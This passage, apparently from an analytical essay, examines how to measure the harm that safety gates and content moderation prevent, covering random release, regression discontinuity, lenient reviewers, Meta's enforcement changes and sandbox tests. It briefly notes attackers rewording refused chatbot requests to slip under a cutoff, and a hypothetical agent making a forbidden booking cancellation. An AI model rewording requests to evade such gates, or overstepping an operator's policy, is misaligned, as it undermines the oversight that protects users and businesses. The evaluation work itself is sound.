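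Suppose that 10,000 fraudulent charges score 100 in one quarter. At a release rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none gets through, which makes the estimate for this group zero. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one gets through, which gives the correct figure of 10,000, and a 26% chance that the estimate is 20,000 or more. The method is unbiased because these estimates average out to the true figure, but any one quarter's estimate is almost useless. A 5% release rate would cut the standard error to about 440, but it would also let through about 500 frauds.

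Releasing fewer cases as the score rises makes sense for Stripe, which mainly wants to know whether to move its cutoff and whether a new model is better. It is less suitable for estimating total prevented harm, because most of that harm may come from high-scoring cases, which are released least often.

If the only downside of releasing flagged cases is the harm they do, a uniform release rate is best for estimating the total. Let hᵢ be the chance that flagged case i does harm if allowed, and pᵢ the chance that the experiment releases it. The expected number of harms from the experiment is Σ hᵢpᵢ, and the variance of the estimate is Σ hᵢ(1/pᵢ − 1). Each case's contribution to both sums is proportional to hᵢ, so giving more dangerous cases a different release rate gains nothing. This argument counts every harm as equal, and it fails if high-scoring cases also do worse damage.

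### A gate that chooses its own training data

Companies often retrain a gate on recent outcomes, but blocked cases have none. Manapat described a fraud model that Stripe retrained after a year, using the same features and method. The new model did much worse than the old one, first on held-back data and then in production. The old model had blocked much of the fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but Manapat did not think this explained such a large drop.

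*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more generally. Its gate is a small model that picks which computations or actions are worth passing to a larger model, so it screens for usefulness instead of danger. If the gate wrongly scores a candidate low, the larger model never tries it, so the mistake is never corrected.

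A safety gate can go wrong in the same way. It might block nearly all requests containing working attack code but allow a few from teachers, whose wording lowers the score. Because those few do no harm, a new model trained only on allowed requests could learn that attack code is a sign of safety.

Adding randomness to a gate doesn't necessarily fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that a gate can choose more randomly among the candidates above its threshold and still give everything below the threshold zero probability of being chosen. Some suppressed candidates have to be run at random, for example through an audit that runs a known share of them. During training, developers can then weight each outcome by 1 divided by the probability that its candidate was run, as Stripe does. It is still an open question how large the audit must be when the model and the incoming cases keep changing,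 and Wang and colleagues consider this the part of their framework most in need of theory.

### What the Nextdoor trials measured

An experiment can also switch a gate off for some people instead of some cases. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, did this with filters that hide offensive content from a member's view without deleting it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 members each, half with the filter and half without. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

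In the 2022 trial, the filter hid a comment after a member reported it and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments were only 12% lower than in the control group, probably because many members had read a comment before anyone reported it.

The next trial, which began in November 2023, removed that delay. Software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and the filter hid anything that scored at least 0.70 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Views of offensive comments fell by about 70%, judging by the averages in the paper.

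Neither trial detected a significant effect on how often members visited, how much they read or posted, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. Only one of the 24 measures showed an effect. In the later trial, the average toxicity of the comments that members viewed fell slightly more for those with the filter, which is unsurprising because the filter hides toxic comments.

Whether the filter prevented harm therefore depends on which harm one means. The later filter prevented nearly all views of offensive posts, but the trials give no evidence that it stopped anyone from abusing their neighbours online. A company that announces a 95% reduction in "offensive content" omits that the reduction was in views of that content.

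The result for offensive writing is weaker than the sample size suggests, because so few members wrote anything offensive. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the later trial, 0.02 standard deviations is about half the average for offensive comments written, so the filter might have cut them by a quarter without the trial detecting it.

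A smaller experiment did find a change in behaviour. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The average toxicity of what those users wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

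Grüning and Katsaros suggest that their filters left behaviour unchanged because members didn't know about them. In earlier research on Facebook that they cite, removing comments and notifying the author reduced later violations, while silently hiding comments had no significant effect. But the browser extension also worked without notice, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The amount hidden may matter more. The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared. In the control group of the later Nextdoor trial, only about one in 1,700 post views was of an offensive post, so even a near-perfect filter barely changed what members saw. The extension's users were also volunteers who spent a lot of time on social media. Nobody has tested which of these differences accounts for the results.

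Hiding toxic content in the extension experiment also led users to spend 22% more time on 38 other websites, mostly other social media, where the extension hid nothing. Measuring exposure only on the three filtered platforms would miss any toxic content users saw on those other sites.

An average effect on exposure can also hide opposite effects on different users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which some users saw randomly drawn content. Among users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand, control users viewed an average of 38 in a month, and those shown random content viewed 49% fewer. Among users who had seen the fewest, control users viewed an average of 10, and those shown random content viewed 3 more.

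### Cases, users, communities and periods

Nextdoor's trials randomized viewers, so an offensive post hidden from one member stayed visible to the control group, and its author still had an audience. The trials can't show what authors would do if Nextdoor hid their posts from everyone, and their behavior could be quite different in that case.

The choice of what to randomize determines which effects an experiment can detect:

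| Unit | What the experiment switches off | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The block on one flagged request, post or payment | Deterrence, and attempts that depend on earlier ones |
| User | All blocks for one account | Effects on other users, and people with several accounts |
| Community | All blocks within a connected group | Attackers who move between groups |
| Period | The whole gate for a day or a week | Effects that last into the next period |

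Randomizing by case gives the most data, but it assumes that cases don't affect one another. Manapat warned that this assumption is probably false for payments, because a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through. The analyst would then count the other attempts as separate frauds prevented, even though the fraud succeeded. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision per payment session, so that either all its attempts go through or none do.

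Deterrence is harder to measure. Suppose the flagged requests in the running example would lead to 10 break-ins a week if the gate let them through, and thieves deterred by the gate would cause another 30 a week if it were removed. Releasing a random 5% of flagged requests gives an estimate near 10, because the deterred thieves never send requests. Their 30 break-ins don't count as prevented harm, which covers only blocked cases, but they would belong in an estimate of the gate's total effect.

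Attackers' ability to learn raises a similar problem. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) reports controlled experiments against services that automate abuse on social media. The experiments compared openly blocking the services with quietly removing their artificial actions later, and found the two approaches can provoke different reactions. With a 5% release rate, the gate still refuses an attacker 19 times out of 20, and the attacker can learn from those refusals. If attackers do adapt, the experiment measures the harm they do after adapting to the gate, and can't show what they would have done if it had never existed.

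Randomizing by user captures more of this. The provider can exempt a random group of accounts and compare total harm per account, which includes harm from requests reworded after a refusal. But thieves who didn't know that some accounts were exempt would still stay away, and those who did know would open accounts until they found an exempt one.

Moderating a post sometimes mainly affects people other than the person who wrote it. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which researchers randomly reported hateful posts to Twitter, which made their removal more likely. Reporting didn't change how active the posters were or how likely they were to post hate again, but the people they had attacked became more active. An analyst who tracked only the posters would have concluded that moderation had no effect.

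Randomizing whole communities keeps attackers and their targets in the same group, but it reduces the effective sample size. If 50,000 users belong to 50 communities and people within each behave alike, the experiment has closer to 50 independent observations than 50,000.

*SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) describes another standard way to handle interference, which is to switch a whole market back and forth between the old and new systems. For a gate, this could mean turning it off in randomly chosen weeks. All users would face the same rule at the same time, but attackers who discover an open week may come back in the next one. Harm can also surface late. Cardholders may take two months to dispute a charge, so the analyst must assign each fraud to the week of the payment, not the week of the complaint. Short open periods also provide little evidence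 about deterrence, because a gate's reputation may take months to fade.

### The price of testing rare harm

When the harm is rare, an experiment may release many cases and see nothing go wrong. If each release has probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

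For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for samples larger than 30, as a reminder that a procedure with no complications so far isn't necessarily safe.

To show that no more than 1 in 10,000 flagged cases would do harm, a provider therefore needs about 30,000 releases with no harm. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, that many releases will cause three harms on average. The provider in the running example flags 200 requests a week, so it would have to release every flagged request for almost three years. At a 5% release rate, it would need about 58 years.

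Finding no harm among the released cases also narrows the estimate of total harm prevented less than it seems to. After 30,000 harmless releases, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, so a gate that blocked a million similar cases could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 100 harms. An upper limit like this can refute an inflated claim, but it can't establish that the gate prevented any harm.

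To estimate how much harm the gate prevents, an experiment has to release some cases that do harm. The relative precision of an estimate of rare harm depends mainly on how many harms the analyst observes. With 100 harms, the 95% interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate, and with 25 it extends about 40%. This holds whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so rarer harm makes the experiment longer but doesn't reduce the number of harms it needs.

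### Which harms a provider can release

Whether 100 harms are acceptable depends on what they are and who suffers them. A hundred frauds of $50 each cost $5,000, which fits within Manapat's imagined monthly budget, and a company can refund the people affected. Spam and mildly offensive posts are also reasonable candidates for this kind of experiment. A trial before launch is easier to justify than switching off a gate that already works, because the control group sees only what the platform was already showing, as in the Nextdoor trials.

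Random release is harder to defend in the running example, even though break-ins are common enough to measure. The year-long experiment at the start of this section would cause 26 break-ins. The victims would be companies that never agreed to take part, and the provider would have let the requests through after its own classifier flagged them as dangerous. Compensation might cover a stolen payment but not the exposure of customers' medical records. I think a provider should rule out random release here, unless it can limit the damage by other means.

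For irreversible harms, such as deaths or the spread of child sexual abuse material, even the three harms expected at the upper limit are too many. A single release that helped someone build a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, so estimates for that harm have to come from risk models. The problem is worse for graver harms because a provider would want to rule out a lower rate, which takes more releases under the rule of three.

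A provider can still test the safer part of the range. For example, it could release a random sample of requests that score between 0.8 and 0.85, if the worst plausible outcome there is minor, and never release anything above that. It could then estimate the harm prevented in that band, but it could still only bound the harm prevented at higher scores. The provider could also limit the experiment to certain topics, as long as it chose them in advance and didn't apply the results to other topics.

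### Delay, review and sandboxes

Providers can make a release less dangerous, but this usually changes the quantity that they estimate.

A provider can hold randomly chosen flagged cases for a day and then let them through. In that time, a cardholder might report a stolen card, or a company might fix the security flaw that a script was meant to find. The experiment compares a permanent block with a one-day delay, which is appropriate if the provider is considering replacing blocks with a waiting period. It will probably underestimate the harm from immediate release, because some attacks work only if they are quick.

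If a human reviewer chooses which flagged requests to release, the released requests are not a random sample of the flagged ones. Suppose the provider draws 100 flagged requests at random, a reviewer releases the 40 that look safe, and one of the 40 leads to a break-in. The other 60 stay blocked and their outcomes are unknown, so releasing all 100 would have led to between 1 and 61 break-ins. Applying the rate of 1 in 40 to all flagged requests would understate the harm if the reviewer is better than chance at spotting danger. The releases still show that blocking at least 39 of the 100 would have prevented no break-in, which is useful to a provider worried about mistaken blocks.

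The reviewer could instead release all 100 and watch them, ready to step in. This restores overlap, but Y(0) now means the harm from a supervised request. If the reviewer stops four attacks midway, the provider has to decide whether to count them as harms, which depends on whether anyone would have been watching without the gate.

A sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, suits the actions of AI agents best. The provider can run a blocked command there and see whether it deletes files or sends data to a stranger. No real system is at risk, so the provider could test every blocked command instead of a sample. But the provider sees only the immediate effect in the copy. A database deleted there may have a backup in the real system, and a message that looked harmless in the copy might have persuaded a real employee to hand over a password. For the network script, a sandbox can show whether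 the code finds weak points, but not what the sender intends.

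## Cutoffs, lenient reviewers and changes of policy

A provider that won't release flagged requests at random may still have unplanned comparisons it can use. A gate with a cutoff of 0.80 treats requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 differently, although they may be almost the same. Human reviewers may differ in strictness. The provider may also loosen the gate one month and keep counting harm afterwards. Each of these can give evidence about blocked cases, though usually about fewer cases than the provider's claim covers.

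### Just above and just below the cutoff

In the running example, one changed word might move a request from 0.799 to 0.801. The senders on either side of 0.8 should therefore be much alike, and if harm drops sharply at exactly that score, the block is the likely reason. This method, regression discontinuity, estimates

(average harm just below 0.8) − (average harm just above 0.8) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | score = 0.8].

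The right-hand side is the harm prevented per blocked request at the cutoff. Suppose 2% of requests just below 0.8 lead to a break-in, and 0.5% of the people refused just above it break in anyway, using a script from elsewhere. The gate then prevents 1.5 break-ins for every 100 requests it blocks at the cutoff.

This figure allows for displacement only if the provider can trace break-ins by people it turned away. A thief who gets the script from another company may never appear in the provider's records. The method works best for outcomes the provider can see on both sides of the cutoff, such as what a user posts next.

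Overlap still fails here, but regression discontinuity instead assumes that average harm would change smoothly across the cutoff if the gate treated requests on both sides alike. Few requests score exactly 0.8, so the analyst uses those in a band around it. A wide band includes requests that differ in more than whether they were blocked, but there may be too few requests in a narrow band to measure the block's effect.

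Attackers can spoil the comparison by choosing their side of the cutoff. If attackers are refused at 0.82, reword their requests and get through at 0.79, the requests just below the cutoff will include an unusual number from determined attackers. The drop in harm at 0.8 will then overstate how much harm the gate prevents. A pile-up of requests just below the cutoff is a warning sign. Chatbots are especially exposed because they refuse immediately and let users try again.

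### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the method to 412 million public Facebook comments that about 1.3 million adults in the United States posted in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

A classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff, so people saw them only if they changed their settings to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cutoff and warned their authors. It also suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day.

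Facebook sometimes deleted comments that scored below the cutoff after users reported them, and other systems exempted some comments that scored above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the cutoff and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, each deletion leads to 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 fewer violations. The result applies only to comments whose deletion depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

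For each thread and each user, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff, gave more weight to the closest ones, and counted what came next. They counted all further comments, and also how often Facebook hid or deleted one, which was their measure of rule-breaking. The main estimates for deletion, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Group followed after the deletion | Change in further comments | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
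|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| The same kind of thread, without the original commenter | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| First-time offenders, over 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders, over 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| Repeat offenders, over 28 days | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) |

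First-time offenders just below the deletion cutoff had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, and deletion cut that number by about half. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a fall in how much these users commented, but they still committed fewer violations. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in short threads. It had no significant effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments, though the confidence intervals were wide.

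Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The estimate for first-time offenders, based on about 723,000 users, rules out a fall of much more than 0.01 violations in the first week. This fits the Nextdoor trials, in which filters that worked without notice didn't change what members wrote.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no pile-up of comments just under the cutoffs. They also repeated the analysis on users' behaviour *before* the comment, which a deletion could not have affected, and found no significant jump. A remaining weakness is that the study relied on Facebook's own moderation to measure rule-breaking, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

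The study could compare deletion only with hiding, because Facebook had hidden most comments just below the deletion cutoff. The researchers think deletion may have a larger effect when compared with no action. Deletion also came with a warning, so the estimates combine the effects of both. They cover only what happened afterwards and exclude the harm the deleted comment would have done to its readers.

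### Why the highest scores stay out of reach

The Facebook estimates hold only at the cutoffs, as the researchers acknowledge. This is a serious limit for a safety gate, because most of its claimed benefit usually comes from cases far above the cutoff.

Suppose the harm rate in the running example is 2% at a score of 0.8, averages 3% among the 150 blocked requests that score below 0.95, and is 60% among the 50 that score higher. The top 50 would then account for 30 break-ins, and the other 150 for about 4 or 5. With no displacement, regression discontinuity would give an estimate of 2 prevented break-ins per 100 blocks. It would give the same estimate if students testing the gate had sent all of the top 50 requests and none would have led to harm.

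Multiplying 2% by 200 blocks gives 4 break-ins, about 30 fewer than the total in the first case. This is the same minimum derived earlier by assuming that harm never falls as the score rises, but with a better measurement of its starting point.

### Moving the cutoff

A provider can learn about more than one point by changing the cutoff. If it raises the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.85, about 50 requests a week that it used to block now go through, and after ten weeks it has outcomes for about 500. If 15 of them led to break-ins, the harm rate in that band is 3%. If a block always stopped the harm, the old cutoff was preventing about 1.5 break-ins a week in that band.

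The provider can also use old records for the same purpose, without letting any new requests through. If it lowered the gate's cutoff from 0.95 to 0.8, it has outcomes for requests scoring between the two from the weeks when they still went through. It may also have logs from before the gate existed, and can run today's classifier on those requests to find the scores they would have received, including scores close to 1.

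Such records are the nearest thing to direct evidence about the highest scores, but using them for this week's blocks assumes that a request scoring 0.9 is as dangerous now as it was when the records were made. Thieves may have become more skilled since then, or the model behind the gate may now write scripts that work. Also, if word spreads that the gate has become looser, more attackers will try it, and the harm rate in the newly opened band will rise above what it was when the gate blocked those requests.

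Comparing only the weeks just before and after the change reduces the drift but leaves fewer outcomes to count.

### Lenient judges

Human decision-makers allow a different kind of comparison, because some are stricter than others. The standard example is bail, where in many courts the judge who happens to be on duty decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. If a lenient judge and a strict one receive similar defendants, the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people the strict judge would have jailed.

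In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to test whether a predictive model could make better decisions than judges. They called this contraction. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return for trial, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return.

The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and hypothetically jail the 10 that the model rates riskiest. All 90 were in fact released, so none of their outcomes has to be estimated. If 8 of the 10 failed to return, only 10 failures remain among the other 80. The strict judge also released 80 defendants, and 14 of them failed to return.

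In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. They also used it to show that the extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If judges had differed only in where they drew the line, stricter judges would have added the riskiest of the people whom more lenient judges released.

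Contraction depends on the two judges receiving similar defendants. If the court sends violent cases to the stricter judge, a comparison of failure rates will mix the effect of the judge with the effect of the caseload. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders closer supervision, the defendants he releases will behave better than they would have if the strict judge had released them. As with D'Amour's loan software, the technique can only test decisions stricter than the lenient judge's, because there is no record of how the 10 people he jailed would have behaved if released.

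The same approach would work for a gate whose flagged cases go to human reviewers. Suppose a provider randomly assigns 1,000 flagged requests to each of two reviewers. One releases 400, which lead to 12 break-ins, and the other releases 100, which lead to 1. If there is no displacement, the stricter reviewer's 300 extra blocks prevented about 11 break-ins, or 3.7 per 100 extra blocks.

That calculation assumes the stricter reviewer blocks everything the other blocks, plus 300 more requests. The New York findings suggest that people may not behave this way. If the two reviewers disagree about which requests are dangerous, the 11 still measures the effect of replacing one reviewer with the other, but it is not the harm in any particular group of 300 requests.

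It also does not cover everything that the stricter reviewer blocked. The lenient reviewer blocked 600 of the same requests, and any number of them might have led to break-ins. The stricter reviewer's 900 blocks could therefore have prevented anywhere from 11 to 611 break-ins. To narrow that range without further assumptions, the provider would need a reviewer who releases almost everything.

### When every case gets the same judge

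An automated gate with a fixed cutoff removes these differences. It gives the network script a score of 0.91 and blocks it, whatever the day or server. This consistency is part of the reason to automate, since a sender's treatment shouldn't depend on who is on duty. But it also means there is no lenient reviewer whose records could show what would have happened if the blocked requests had been allowed.

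Data from other gates can't easily replace the missing outcomes. A rival provider may allow requests that score 0.91, but thieves have good reason to choose the more lenient provider, which would make its harm rate higher than the first provider's would be under the same rule. Comparing two versions of a classifier running side by side would work better, as long as the provider assigns each request to a version at random, which is close to running an experiment.

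A gate built on a language model may give different answers to the same request. If it would block a certain request 95 times in 100, then 5 in 100 such requests go through by chance, and overlap holds for requests of that kind. The provider could estimate that probability by running the gate many times on each stored request. But the variation is probably concentrated among borderline requests. If the gate blocks obvious attack code every time, the provider still can't observe what happens when those requests go through.

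Where humans can override the gate, some similar cases get different decisions. The provider can use this variation if it assigns cases to reviewers at random and records who decided each one. If staff choose which cases to review, the released cases are again a selected group.

### Meta loosens its enforcement

A company can also compare the harm before and after it changes a gate for everyone. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would reduce automated enforcement on Facebook and Instagram. It would still search for illegal content and the most serious violations, but would rely more on user reports for the rest.

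Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. Meta also raised the score other systems needed before removing content, and sometimes required several layers of review. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of items a day, and estimated that 10% to 20% of those removals may have been wrong.

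Meta tracks harm mainly through prevalence, the share of all content views that show violating content. It estimates prevalence by having people label the content in a sample of views, and it reports a 95% range. A prevalence of 0.07% means 7 in every 10,000 views were of violating content. Using this measure means treating harm as proportional to views and leaving out private messages.

Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) calls prevalence the company's most important metric because it counts the hate speech people see after enforcement has missed it. Prevalence is a better measure than a count of removals, but it still measures observed harm. Using it to estimate what the gate prevented requires knowing what prevalence would have been under different enforcement.

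The first results after the change showed that Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The two ranges meet at 0.07%, so there may have been almost no change. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of 29% to 50%.

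Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a burst of sharing in March. It attributed the rise in violent content to both more sharing and its own work to reduce mistakes, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

### Six quarters, five explanations

The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook continued to change after that:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
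|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The numbers in the first and last rows are correct, but they alone don't show that violent content tripled after Meta loosened its enforcement. Prevalence can rise because the gate misses more, people post more violent material, the platform shows it to more people, or reviewers label more of the same material as violating.

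Labelling has been a problem throughout the series. Measured violent content rose even before the policy change, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed the rise to better training for labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a similar explanation for increases in violent content and nudity on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook. If that is right, the figures from before and after the third quarter of 2025 measure somewhat different things.

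Meta could test this explanation by asking its newly trained reviewers to label a stored sample of views from an earlier quarter. If they found a prevalence of 0.18% where the old reviewers had found 0.09%, labelling would account for nearly all of the jump. In its summary, Meta attributes the jump "largely" to labelling but gives no such figure.

The best evidence that looser enforcement mattered is Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes that quarter's rise in violent content to the company's own changes. Meta knew which systems it had altered and had little to gain from blaming itself. But it didn't say how large the effect was and had already taken steps to reverse it.

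The later explanations are harder to assess. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credited better detection for the fall at the end of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then attributed the rise by the second quarter of 2026 to unnamed real-world events. Prevalence on Instagram rose by the same 0.05 percentage points, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. A war or a widely filmed attack could have caused both increases, but so could a change in enforcement or labelling that affected both platforms.

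The same report credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta had used them to close gaps in enforcement, so the explanation is plausible. But Meta had said in March 2026 that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

If similar models remove content and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they could make the same errors. For example, a model might remove the nudity it recognizes but miss images in an unusual style. A similar model that labels the sample may miss the same images, and measured prevalence would then fall by more than people's actual exposure to nudity. Meta hasn't said whether this happened. Human labels on a random part of the sample would show whether it did.

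### What the series can support

Judging the policy change by how prevalence moved afterwards means assuming that prevalence would have stayed level if Meta had changed nothing. Supporters of the change rely on this assumption if they argue that prevalence barely moved in the first quarter, so the enforcement Meta dropped had been preventing very little. Critics rely on it too if they answer that violent content rose by at least 29% in three months. If people happened to post less bullying that quarter, the looser rules could have done real damage even though prevalence stayed flat. If a violent event had led people to post more violent content, prevalence would have risen under the old rules too.

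The worldwide average can also hide a local change. Meta reported its early reduction in mistakes for the United States, but it publishes prevalence as a single global estimate. If Americans accounted for a tenth of all views and bullying in their feeds doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the global figure would rise only from 0.07% to 0.077%, which Meta could reasonably describe as a small increase.

Even a perfect estimate of the change would cover only what Meta's old rules stopped and its new ones let through, as with a moved cutoff. It would not measure how much harm the remaining systems prevent, and those still handle the most serious violations.

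### Counting threats from outside

Researchers outside Meta found much larger increases. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that violent threats against lawmakers of both parties had quadrupled.

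Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts. It also reports that the number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, because Meta had begun to recommend political content more heavily at around the same time. Dividing by the number of comments changes the picture:

| Type of comment | Count before | Count after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
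|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

A comment was about two-thirds more likely to contain a threat after the change, but no more likely to contain harassment. The fourfold increase in the number of threats matters to the lawmakers who received them, but it combines any effect of the looser rules with that of promoting political content. The rates don't fully separate these effects either, because wider promotion may have brought in angrier strangers. The earlier period also included a presidential election, and the later one included the start of a new administration.

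When the researchers collected the comments could matter too. If they gathered both periods at the same time, Facebook would have had longer to remove threats from the earlier one, which would make it look cleaner. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments cited in the study disappeared shortly before its publication, so removal can come late.

An earlier study by the Anti-Defamation League illustrates the same difficulty. The League's researchers analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Daily comments rose significantly from February 4, 2025, and the increase included both hateful and harmless comments. Weaker enforcement against hate can't directly explain a rise in harmless comments, so something else must have been driving traffic to those pages.

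Meta responded to the CCDH study by saying its own data showed stable hate-speech prevalence throughout 2025. This is consistent with the study's count, because hate could have risen on the pages of 100 politicians without noticeably changing a worldwide average of views.

CCDH also cited Meta's reports, which showed automatic removals of harmful content falling from 35 million to 17.2 million in six months. The drop of 17.8 million counts removals, not the harms that followed. Some of those removals would have been mistakes, and users could still report the rest of the content. Meta now publishes its precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of actions on content that correctly identified a violation. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook. But this measure gives an item that nobody would have viewed the same weight as one that would have reached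 a million people.

### Adding a comparison group

Policy changes rarely happen one at a time. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in American courts, where risk-assessment software was often introduced alongside wider reforms by prosecutors. Jail populations fell in some places, but it is difficult to say how much the software contributed.

A group that the change didn't affect can help. If both groups experience the same elections, news and seasonal patterns, the analyst can subtract the second group's change from the first's:

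effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group).

This is difference-in-differences, and it replaces the assumption that nothing else changed with a weaker one, that everything else changed both groups equally.

*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studies Reddit's closure of about 2,000 communities in June 2020. It compares nearly 17,000 regular users of 15 banned communities with a similar number of users from three large communities that stayed open, over the seven months before and the seven months after the ban. Users of the banned communities who remained on Reddit became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of users raised their toxicity by more than 70%.

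In their data, a simple before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate the ban's effect on commenting. The affected users posted 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but the comparison users also posted 28% fewer, so the ban accounts for perhaps 4 or 5 percentage points of the drop. The ban had a clearer effect on departures. 15.6% of the affected users left, compared with 1.8% of the comparison users, and most of that difference is probably due to the ban.

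The comparison still works only if both groups would have followed similar trends without the ban. People who spent their time in a banned political community may have reacted differently to the 2020 election from people who mostly answered casual questions. Similar trends before the ban would make this condition more believable, but couldn't prove it.

Meta may be able to use teenagers as a comparison group. When it loosened enforcement for adults, it said it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for reports. If bullying in American adults' feeds rose after January 2025 while teenagers' exposure stayed level, the looser rules would be a more convincing explanation than a burst of sharing in March. Teenagers see different content and differ from adults in other ways, so Meta would first need to show that the two groups' figures moved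 together before the change. This would require prevalence figures by age and country, which the global series does not provide.

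## Test runs with the gate on and off

In a simulated booking system with invented customers, an agent's forbidden cancellation harms nobody, so researchers can run the same task with the gate on and off. No responsible provider would let its most dangerous flagged cases through in live use just to observe the outcome. In the simulation, every kind of case that the gate blocks also occurs with the gate off, so overlap holds by construction.

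Some tests also record the outcome of the blocked action. To collect training examples for a gate, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, used a resettable sandbox to execute every valid call an agent proposed, including those the gate would have blocked. This let them observe Y(0), at least for the immediate effect, in cases where a deployed system has no record of it.

### Replaying a log and rerunning an episode

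Suppose an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy, refunds the fare and emails the customer. To estimate what a block would have changed, an analyst could delete the cancellation from the log and keep everything else. This replay assumes the agent would have carried on as before, which is unlikely here. An agent that can't cancel the booking might ask the customer a question, look for another way to cancel, or give up, and it would have little reason to refund the fare.

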